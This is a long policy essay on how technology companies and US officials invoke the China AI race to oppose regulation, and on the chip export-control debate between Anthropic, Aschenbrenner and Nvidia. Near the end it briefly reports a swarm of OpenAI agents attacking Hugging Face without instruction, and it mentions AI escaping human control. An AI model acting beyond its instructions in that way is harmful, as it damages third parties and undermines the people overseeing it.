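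Judging by the evidence from 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke did not understate Beijing's aims when they said that it wasn't currently racing. Commentators who claimed that America was pursuing AGI while China focused on practical uses did understate them, because the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) was already five years old. For example, Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) presented general readers with a contrast between Washington and Silicon Valley's fascination with AGI and China's "steady, iterative progress", but left out China's own AGI research. Johnson erred in the other direction. His word "central" went beyond his evidence, and he required less proof that China was ambitious than that it wasn't.

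Some developments would be hard for one side or the other to explain:

- The central government sets up a national AGI project with its own budget, deadline and leader. Publishing how much the science foundation already spends on AGI would be a smaller step in the same direction.
- Officials take advanced chips away from ordinary users and reserve them for one or two developers. This would be stronger evidence of a race than any speech.
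- Beijing accepts slower adoption in order to pay for AGI research. So far it has not had to choose in public.
- The state cuts funding for BIGAI and similar institutes, or drops AGI from its next set of plans. This would suggest that the 2026 wording was a gesture to scientists.
- Internal Party documents show what Zheng told the Politburo in April 2025 and what its members decided afterwards.

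## How have companies and their allies used China to oppose AI regulation?

In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer, citing The New Yorker, reports that one official came to think the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". No such project has come to light since. China's 2017 AI plan set a target for the size of its AI industry, and BIGAI, the clearest case of a state-backed AGI laboratory, opened three years later.

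Altman wanted money rather than relief from a law, and OpenAI found it elsewhere, including $13 billion from Microsoft. But executives and investors later used much the same argument against regulation. They said that if China is racing to dominate AI, rules that slow American companies help China win.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim trace the history of this argument in *When the Chips Are Down*, which Rendall and colleagues list as an unpublished paper of April 2026. The four found that the technology industry had used the race narrative to seek export controls, military partnerships and looser regulation. Lu based much of her article in Transformer, which Hashim edits, on the paper. In the article, she compares what executives and investors have said about China since 2017, in testimony, advertisements and submissions to government, with the policies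 they wanted.

This method can show that companies made the argument and stood to gain from it, but not how often they relied on other arguments or whether the China argument changed anyone's vote. Lu grants that some of the people she quotes are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Ó hÉigeartaigh had been harsher in his 2025 essay. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he wrote that many of those promoting the race narrative benefit from it directly, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

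### Privacy and antitrust, 2018 to 2022

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Senators were considering privacy rules. Zuckerberg told them that Chinese technology companies were "a real strategic and competitive threat", and that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". A news photographer also captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" in case a senator proposed breaking up Facebook.

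The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, followed this argument through later disputes. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, Zuckerberg's deputy, said people worried about the power of American technology companies but also realised that Chinese ones "are not going to be broken up". In September 2021 the CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper on the national security risks of antitrust bills before the House. Its objections included these:

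- The ACCESS Act would make leading American companies share data and work with other services, including foreign ones.
- The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would severely limit acquisitions by American companies but not by their foreign rivals.
- The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would make it harder for companies to resist malicious activity.

The same month, 12 former security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, warned in a letter that an antitrust crackdown could "cede U.S. tech leadership to China". Politico then found that all 12 had ties to organisations funded by or linked to large technology companies. Readers of the letter needed to know about these ties, but they don't show that the officials were wrong.

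Events in China are a better reason to doubt the argument. Beijing was taking tougher antitrust action against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent. Some analysts think it was mainly reasserting control over private companies, but Sandberg's description of Chinese companies as free from such pressure was still out of date. President Biden had also rejected the lobbyists' reasoning in a July 2021 executive order, which said the answer to foreign monopolies was "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization". Congress passed none of the three bills, but the companies had other objections to them, so this doesn't prove that the China argument was decisive.

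The privacy dispute is a clearer case of companies and their allies ignoring research. In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a federal privacy bill could hurt American competitiveness during "a global race with China". People who argued this way often assumed that Chinese companies could use personal data without restriction. AI Now cites work on China's growing body of data protection law by Samm Sacks, Graham Webster and Rogier Creemers, all specialists in Chinese technology policy. They had shown that China did regulate personal data, though they did not claim that the law was adequate or that Beijing enforced it well. In August 2018, four months after Zuckerberg's testimony, Webster co-wrote an article called "The Data Arms Race Is No Excuse for Abandoning Privacy". Congress didn't pass the privacy bill either.

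AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* collects dozens of such statements from 2017 to 2023. It is useful for finding who said what, but it needs checking. It dates Zuckerberg's argument to August 2018, though he testified in April, and the NSCAI's final report to May 2021, though it came out in March. Many entries, such as the FBI director's warnings about Chinese hacking, aren't about domestic regulation, so a longer list for 2023 doesn't show that more people were using China to oppose rules.

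### From the "pause" to California's safety bill

In March 2023 a group of researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, replied that a pause would strengthen competitors such as China. Sankar worried that AI with Chinese constraints, such as Beijing's requirement that chatbots "display socialist characteristics", would become the world's standard. Opponents of privacy law, by contrast, had described China as a place without rules.

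The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further that year, writing in an essay opposing AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". He was ranking a Chinese victory above every accident or misuse that a safety rule might prevent, and no study of Chinese AI could establish that ranking by itself. Ding, Xiao and Toner, whose research was the closest to his subject, argued in Foreign Affairs the same year that Congress could regulate AI without losing the lead. They exaggerated how far behind China was, but Andreessen still needed to answer their conclusion.

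Companies didn't always cite China to make their case. At the first Senate hearing Leach studied, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. In the passages Leach quotes, she justified this by the need to protect innovation.

The next large dispute was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them, which Transformer calls the first American proposal of its kind. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their state representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

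To support this strong prediction about a bill on testing, the campaign needed to estimate how long the tests would delay American developers and compare that delay with China's average lag of about seven months. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, as the campaign wanted, but he gave a different reason. His main stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not people used them in risky ways.

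### The race as federal policy

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. The order had required companies whose models passed a certain threshold to give the government their safety test results before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's AI chief, said R1 showed that Trump was right to revoke the order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

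R1 was a real advance, and Sacks was right that the competition was close. But R1 was poor evidence against the order, because OpenAI had released o1 while the order was in force, and o1 scored slightly higher. American companies might have moved faster without the order, but R1's quality doesn't show that they would have.

In March 2025 OpenAI and Google commented on the administration's planned AI Action Plan. By Transformer's count, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every proposal to the rivalry with China. It wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government and fewer copyright restrictions on training data. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Google wrote more mildly of a "global AI competition" in which policy would determine the outcome.

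OpenAI's date matches the goal in China's 2017 plan, so this claim had some basis in official documents, although becoming a world leader is not quite the same as overtaking America. The policy conclusions are harder to judge. Data centres are obviously relevant to the competition, but the copyright argument depends on how much worse American models would be without the disputed material. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want copyright restrictions gone, whatever China did.

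The administration published the plan, "Winning the Race", that July. It called for the government to remove regulatory barriers, speed up AI infrastructure, buy more AI and discourage state regulation. This was close to what OpenAI had asked for, but Trump had begun to loosen AI rules before OpenAI sent its comments. Several of his advisers also came from the industry and may already have supported these policies. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, a company that supplies the Pentagon.

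Officials also applied the argument to the military. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment means that an AI's behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

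### The attempt to suspend state AI laws

While officials were drafting the plan, Republicans in Congress sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed on 22 May 2025 as part of a larger budget bill. That month Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, announced a hearing on AI and said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with European-style rules. Arbel and Tokson collected similar statements from other supporters of the moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China", a lobbyist complained of a "fractured, state-by-state system", and advertisers told the public that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

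The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements in 2025 about the AI race and the need to protect "America's competitive edge". Its chief executive, Doug Kelly, argued that a "patchwork of uncoordinated state laws" would give China a chance to surge ahead.

Congress did not enact the moratorium. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the budget bill. Its supporters had already lost by then, so the margin exaggerates the opposition, but the vote is still the best evidence that the China argument has limits. Many senators accepted that America was in a race with China without concluding that states should have no AI laws. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "everywhere".

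In 2026 some opponents of regulation began to accuse its supporters of helping Beijing. After Senator Bernie Sanders appeared on a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI rules, Kelly responded that Chinese propagandists were trying to persuade Americans to stop building data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". *The US-China AI war heats up*, in the Washington Examiner, claimed that Beijing appeared to be orchestrating a campaign against data centres through Sanders. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which wants more computing infrastructure in America, described a foreign influence campaign lasting several years and said the choice was "between American AI or Chinese AI".

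Appearing with Chinese scientists is not evidence that Sanders works for Beijing, though foreign governments do run influence campaigns and one may well have targeted data centres. Americans also have their own reasons to object. LatestLY's *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*, an Associated Press report, mentions voters' fears about jobs and electricity bills.

### Lobbying and election money

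In August 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate its spending with candidates). It says it supports candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It raised more than $100 million ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, about as much as Open Philanthropy has given CSET in total. Meta set up two super PACs of its own, one for AI policy in California and one for candidates in other state elections.

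Leading the Future was trying to influence who would write the rules, not the outcome of any single rule. Wins for its candidates wouldn't show that voters accepted the China argument, because people choose candidates for many reasons. The fund could still affect policy if legislators believed they would face a well-funded opponent for supporting a safety bill.

The companies also gave money directly to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised a record $239 million. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta gave $1 million each, as did Altman and Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. The six corporate gifts made up about 2.5% of the fund, so they probably bought the companies goodwill more than control.

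In its 2025 report on AI companies' power, the AI Now Institute argues that companies at first used the China argument mostly to block rules such as privacy and antitrust laws. More recently, it says, they have used it to win investment, subsidies and other state support by claiming that their success is in the national interest. The institute calls this the "AI arms race 2.0" and thinks it has made the largest companies look too strategically important to fail. The rivalry with China has also cost some of them money, because it led Washington to restrict chip sales.

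### The executive order of May 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software, made some Trump officials more willing to regulate. They drafted an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government their most advanced models between 14 and 90 days before release, so that federal agencies could check them for dangers to banks, utilities and other vital services. An earlier version would have made this compulsory, according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*.

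Trump called off the signing of the AI executive order on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had reportedly pressed him to delay. Anonymous officials told The Washington Post that the three had warned him about slowing a technology that the American economy now depended on. On these accounts, Trump publicly cited China after the three had raised the economy with him. The Standard's *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China*, a Reuters report, adds that industry advocates feared the order would reduce profits if it delayed new models or forced companies to change them.

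Supporters of the order also cited security, warning that without oversight, foreign governments could use tools like Mythos against the United States. Concern about China could therefore have led Trump to sign the order as easily as to postpone it.

The postponement lasted less than two weeks. By 2 June Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). That limit was a third of the draft's, but the administration had still accepted the idea of reviewing models before release.

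### The slowdown debate of September 2026

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. He predicted that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet. Altman and Musk expressed similar views, and Google's leaders also supported a coordinated slowdown, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Politicians were using China as a reason to refuse the slowdown these industry leaders wanted.

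Two days later Trump called the idea a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" he wrote, in a statement that Rendall and colleagues quote. On 15 September the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that America would lose its edge to China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development, and that companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was milder, saying he wanted to hold AI laboratories accountable for what they created but also thought it important to stay ahead.

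Johnson's reply partly addressed something Amodei had not proposed. Amodei wanted to slow the whole field while keeping America ahead of China. He shared much of his critics' alarm, writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world" and asking Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also thought slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told WYSO that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation means if America also restricts China's access to computing power.

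Beijing responded to the part of the essay about containment. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Qi (2026), writing in the same newspaper, reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts said both American camps wanted to contain China. State media have an obvious interest in making this claim, which obscures a real disagreement over safety. But both camps did use fear of China to support their positions.

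Not every company leader wanted to slow down. In an August essay, Zuckerberg had stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Congress was divided. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the autumn recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Trump and Xi had planned to discuss AI governance at a summit on 24 September, and afterwards both governments announced a dialogue on AI. Trump had rejected a slowdown at home because of China, but he still agreed to talks with it.

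### The companies' defence

Companies can fairly say that the competition with China is real. By most broad measures, the best Chinese models were only five to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026. That September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and America's cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

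A delay also takes up a larger share of a small lead. The longest review in the May draft, 90 days, would equal about 40% to 60% of a lead of five to eight months. A review would shorten the lead by less than that, because a company can keep developing its next model while officials examine the last one, and because participation was voluntary. But a company that had to hold back a finished product for three months would lose sales.

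The complaint about state laws is also reasonable in principle. A developer that sells the same model everywhere might have to meet 50 sets of requirements, and small companies are less able to afford the lawyers. A single federal standard would solve this problem, but the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state rules even if Congress wrote none of its own.

The companies' most credible objections are specific. For example, the CCIA was concerned that foreign services could obtain American data under the ACCESS Act. A legislator could check that concern against the bill and add a safeguard without deciding who was winning the AI race. The claim that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead" gave legislators nothing similar to check or fix. Abiri thinks well-designed rules often help innovation, so companies that claim a rule is costly should be able to say which provision causes the cost and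 how large it is.

### Did they use the research?

The companies mostly ignored the research. Hardly any of the statements that Transformer, AI Now, and Arbel and Tokson quote are based on a study of Chinese AI, which isn't surprising, since slogans and short speeches rarely come with sources. So careful work by groups like CSET played little visible part in the campaigns against SB 1047 and state AI laws. Those campaigns needed only the general belief that China was a dangerous competitor, which the public could have picked up from news reports and politicians.

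Executives' factual claims often didn't match the research. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee in 2023 that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. This is very unlikely to have been true of total spending, because private investment in AI is many times larger in the United States. It may have been closer to the truth for government spending alone, but CSET had estimated that the two governments spent similar amounts in 2018. Wang was arguing for more military spending on AI, and Scale had received a $249 million Pentagon deal the year before.

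Some think tanks took part in the campaigns themselves, so critics can't blame only the companies for misusing neutral research. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, said in 2022 that supporters of antitrust action ignored its effect on American competitiveness. Two months later, his institute published "Wake Up, America: China Is Overtaking the United States in Innovation Capacity". Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council, wrote in 2019 that Western executives had heard about Xi declaring "a sort of space race or Manhattan Project around AI", much the same claim that Altman had made two years earlier. Eric Schmidt's SCSP, which AI Now counts among the promoters of the race narrative, warned in 2022 that America was "perilously and unwittingly close to ceding" its lead.

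Opponents and supporters of regulation have also both cited Stanford University's AI reports, which found that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed quickly. A Washington Examiner writer used this finding to argue that America must build data centres faster and defeat the campaign against them. Abiri, citing a fall in the gap from 9% to 2% in 13 months, argued that American leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules. The measurement may be sound, but neither conclusion follows without more evidence about the drawbacks of the rules and what they would prevent.

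## Who uses the China threat to argue for export controls, and who plays it down to sell chips?

Some of the people who worry most about losing control of AI cite the China threat to argue for tighter restrictions on selling chips to China. Opponents of antitrust bills and state AI laws also cited the threat, but they were arguing for looser regulation. The main corporate opponent of tighter chip restrictions is Nvidia, which could sell more chips if the restrictions were removed.

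### A lead as time for safety work

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that America needs a lead over China partly for the sake of safety. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Once AI can do AI research, it speeds up its own development, and years of progress take months.
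2. Whoever gets there first gains a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had far better technology and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.
3. At some point developers may have to hold back for perhaps six months, to make sure they can control what they are building.
4. A country that is two years ahead can afford this. A country that is two months ahead can't, because its rival could overtake it.

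Aschenbrenner thought the hope of a safety treaty was "fanciful". America and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly broke a treaty could win outright. He wanted America to wait until it was clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace", published that October, proposed a similar bargain.

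Export controls were only part of Aschenbrenner's plan. He thought China had a reasonable chance of making adequate chips in large numbers within a few years. He also expected it to build power stations faster than America and to steal the best algorithms, so he called most urgently for better security at American laboratories. He admitted he did not know the Communist Party's intentions, but told readers to assume "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". That assumption can be sensible when planning for the worst case, but it isn't evidence that such an effort exists.

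### How Amodei's argument changed

Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued for export controls on military grounds and didn't mention safety research. It came out in January 2025, about a week after DeepSeek released R1. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would have. If China had the chips too, he argued, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses and perhaps take a commanding lead. If it didn't, America and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for a while, and could use it to build even better AI.

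404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* summed up the CEO's essay as a choice between American-owned and Chinese-owned all-powerful AI. The summary is hostile, but the essay gave little reason to think an American monopoly would be safe as well as democratic.

Many people took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion. Some were types that Nvidia could legally sell to China at the time, and smugglers probably supplied others. He argued that it is possible to hide $1 billion of trade, but hard to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

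He also found DeepSeek's low costs unsurprising. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek's V3 was about a factor of two behind American models developed a year earlier, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much to train.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) brought safety back into the argument. Anthropic thinks tighter controls on chips and distillation could give America a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It warns that a close race would put pressure on companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test, a version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are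 good reasons to worry about Chinese models, but they don't show that a longer lead would make American models safer.

### Would a longer lead help?

A lead results in more safety work only if developers use the extra time for it. Anthropic's three proposals in the paper were to close the loopholes in chip controls, stop distillation and export more American AI. None of these would make an American company slow down. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that the real race is mostly among American companies, a longer lead over China wouldn't end it.

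In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding also doubts that a large American lead would produce safer outcomes. He cites a model by Armstrong and colleagues in which adding more teams to a race sometimes reduces the danger. But that finding is about the number of teams, not the gap between them, so it doesn't settle whether a large lead would be safer.

Ding's stronger objections are about time. He points out that Amodei's deadline of 2026 or 2027 had become 2028 in Anthropic's paper. He also warns that controls could speed up China's own chip industry and make cooperation on safety harder. One reader replied that Ding had barely considered that AI might improve enormously in a short time. The dispute depends largely on how fast AI advances. If it transforms military power within two years, new Chinese chip factories will come too late to matter, but if that takes ten years or more, China could have an independent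 chip industry that America can't restrict.

Another criticism is that this talk helps cause the race it warns about. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls Aschenbrenner's account "performative", meaning it makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. Aschenbrenner answers that Beijing will join the race anyway once it sees what is at stake. China had state-backed AGI research years before he wrote, so American essays didn't create its interest. They could still help turn that interest into a race, though the evidence so far suggests Beijing hasn't joined one.

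Critics also say the argument serves the people who make it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, was fairly open about the commercial side when he told ChinaTalk that American hardware shouldn't help Chinese data centres reach the frontier or "compete with U.S. companies". Aschenbrenner later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Aalborg University.

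These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't refute them. Aschenbrenner founded his fund after OpenAI fired him, and his investments are at least consistent with his predictions. Amodei called many claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated", which would be surprising if he only wanted protection from a competitor.

### A Chinese engineer's reply

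Amodei's DeepSeek essay attracted a lot of attention among Chinese AI engineers, one of whom wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." A longer rebuttal spread widely in China before Geopolitechs published it in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*.

The engineer agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's success was predictable and came from excellent engineering, not a new scientific principle. He also granted that the controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs. But he thought AI was more like energy or cloud computing, which many countries eventually have, than like nuclear weapons. Most of what DeepSeek needed was already in published papers and open-source code, so he believed it could have built an early version of R1 without any data from OpenAI.

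The engineer was probably right that controls can't keep China out permanently, but Amodei's case depends only on a delay of a year or two at the right moment. The engineer's argument is stronger against Amodei's further hope that America could turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

### Nvidia's case for selling

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI chief, argued that selling chips to China strengthens America because it keeps Chinese developers building on American technology. Otherwise, they said, those developers would buy from Huawei, which could use the revenue to improve its chips and sell them abroad. Treasury officials under Biden had also wanted to keep China dependent on American technology.

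Huang plays down the danger from China but not the ability of its AI developers. On the BG2 podcast in September 2025, he said that China was "nanoseconds" behind America, which made the controls look futile. In July 2025 he told CNN that the Chinese military wouldn't rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply. This overlooks that the military can benefit from the chips without buying them. Anthropic notes that the Chinese military is buying commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia chips.

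On the same podcast, Huang called "China hawk" a "badge of shame" and said such people weren't patriotic. Sacks has attacked supporters of the controls over their funding from effective altruists and the Biden officials who went to work for Anthropic. But there is little sign that Open Philanthropy paid for particular conclusions, and Nvidia has given money to think tanks too. Nvidia's interest is also more direct, since it would be paid for every chip it sold. We can't tell from either side's funding whether the sales would help the Chinese military.

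In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. The next month, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications case by case. Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) attributes the looser controls partly to Huang's lobbying. Aschenbrenner had expected Washington to treat AI more and more as a matter of national security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of his forecasts, counts the looser controls among the things he didn't foresee.

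At Davos in January, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea so that Boeing could make a profit. The comparison is poor because a chip has many civilian uses and China already had large numbers of similar chips. The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China* describes a better argument he made on a podcast soon afterwards. If both countries had equally powerful AI, he said, the result could be less stable than nuclear deterrence because each side might believe it could win a war.

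By mid-September 2026 Trump was still open to selling H200 chips to China, but Beijing had avoided buying them in order to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Trump had kept the controls on the most advanced chips but had held back from tougher action against smuggling through Southeast Asia, while Washington was wary of provoking Beijing into restricting rare earth exports.

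Beijing's reluctance weakens the argument that sales will keep China dependent, because a government determined to make its own chips can discourage companies from buying foreign ones whenever it likes. The reluctance is also consistent with Ding's fear that the controls push China towards self-sufficiency, although Anthropic points out that Beijing's largest chip programmes began years before the controls. Chinese developers may not share their government's reluctance, since they still wanted Nvidia's chips in November.

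### Have the controls slowed Chinese developers?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody knows by how much, because we can't see how they would have done with unlimited chips. The most direct evidence comes from executives at leading Chinese laboratories, cited by Anthropic, who name the shortage of computing power as a chief constraint and blame export controls for it. One executive called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

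Amodei's estimate of falling costs allows a rough conversion from chips to months. Suppose that one country has *c* times as much computing power as another, and that developers everywhere need four times less of it each year to reach the same quality. The country with less will match its rival's current model after *t* years, where

4^*t* = *c*.

Anthropic cites a study that found America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China if it tightened the controls. That would put China about 21 months behind, within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months.

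But the formula does badly on a known case. Grok 3 used roughly 90 times as much training compute as R1, which would imply a lag of about 39 months, but the two models came out within about a month of each other and scored about the same. xAI may have used its chips inefficiently, so this one case doesn't refute the general relationship. It does suggest that a forecast of 12 to 24 months is unreliable.

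Anthropic argues that China lags only slightly because of loopholes in the export controls, including smuggling and the renting of American chips in other countries. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centres, which current controls don't cover. These gaps are real, but if every Chinese failure is credited to the controls and every success is blamed on loopholes, then the performance of Chinese models can't count as evidence against the controls.

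Amodei made a more testable claim in a July 2026 letter. According to *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026), he wrote that China cannot build models more powerful than America's without American chips. That month Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Kimi K3 was still about five months behind the best American models on Epoch's index, so it did not disprove Amodei's claim. A Chinese developer would disprove it by taking the lead using Chinese chips.

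The export controls may matter more now than when R1 came out. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies, which implies that the controls had barely slowed it by then. He expected the gap in chips to grow much larger in the next generation of data centres. On Epoch's index, the gap in AI between the two countries widened between R1's release and the end of 2025, although NDTV reports that China has "continuously narrowed the gap" despite the controls. The widening on Epoch's index fits Amodei's prediction, but American companies also had more money to spend.

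### Can America slow down and stay ahead?

At Davos, Amodei said that America couldn't slow down because its adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown. He said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to.

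Amodei still wanted Washington to stop selling China advanced chips, and urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. He asks why anyone should assume that America would control the AI that gave it the lead if AI could become powerful enough to escape human control.

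Export controls and a slowdown are compatible up to a point, because controls could lengthen America's lead and a slowdown would use some of it. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks the West could slow down without losing its dominance because China is too far behind. That is plausible for a pause of a few weeks, but Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", and the current lead is only about five to eight months. If America slowed down by a year on its own, China would probably overtake it. Even if the lead were 12 to 24 months, America would have to use up most of it, so it couldn't also keep the lead as large as possible.

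Amodei's plan therefore needs China to slow down too, which is its third step. He describes four levels of coordination with Beijing, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. The columnist tests the plan against a mathematical model of a two-player race, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops only when it fears a catastrophe more, and having fewer chips doesn't make it stop. The columnist complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing data about AI incidents with Beijing.

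Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Stan, objected that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. The objection is reasonable, though a simple model can't predict what Beijing will do. Evidence of accidents could give Chinese leaders their own reason to slow down, but a chip ban gives them a reason to distrust an American offer to cooperate. Aschenbrenner would reply that China will only make a deal once it knows it can't win. Export controls would limit how far China could get if America paused alone, but they make an agreed pause harder to negotiate.

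Export controls could also make an agreement harder to check. Amodei cites the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet missiles, as a model for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Satellites could count missiles, but the columnist notes that a data centre training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Ding suggests that features built into chips might one day help with verification. That would be harder if the controls had already led China to design and make all its own chips.

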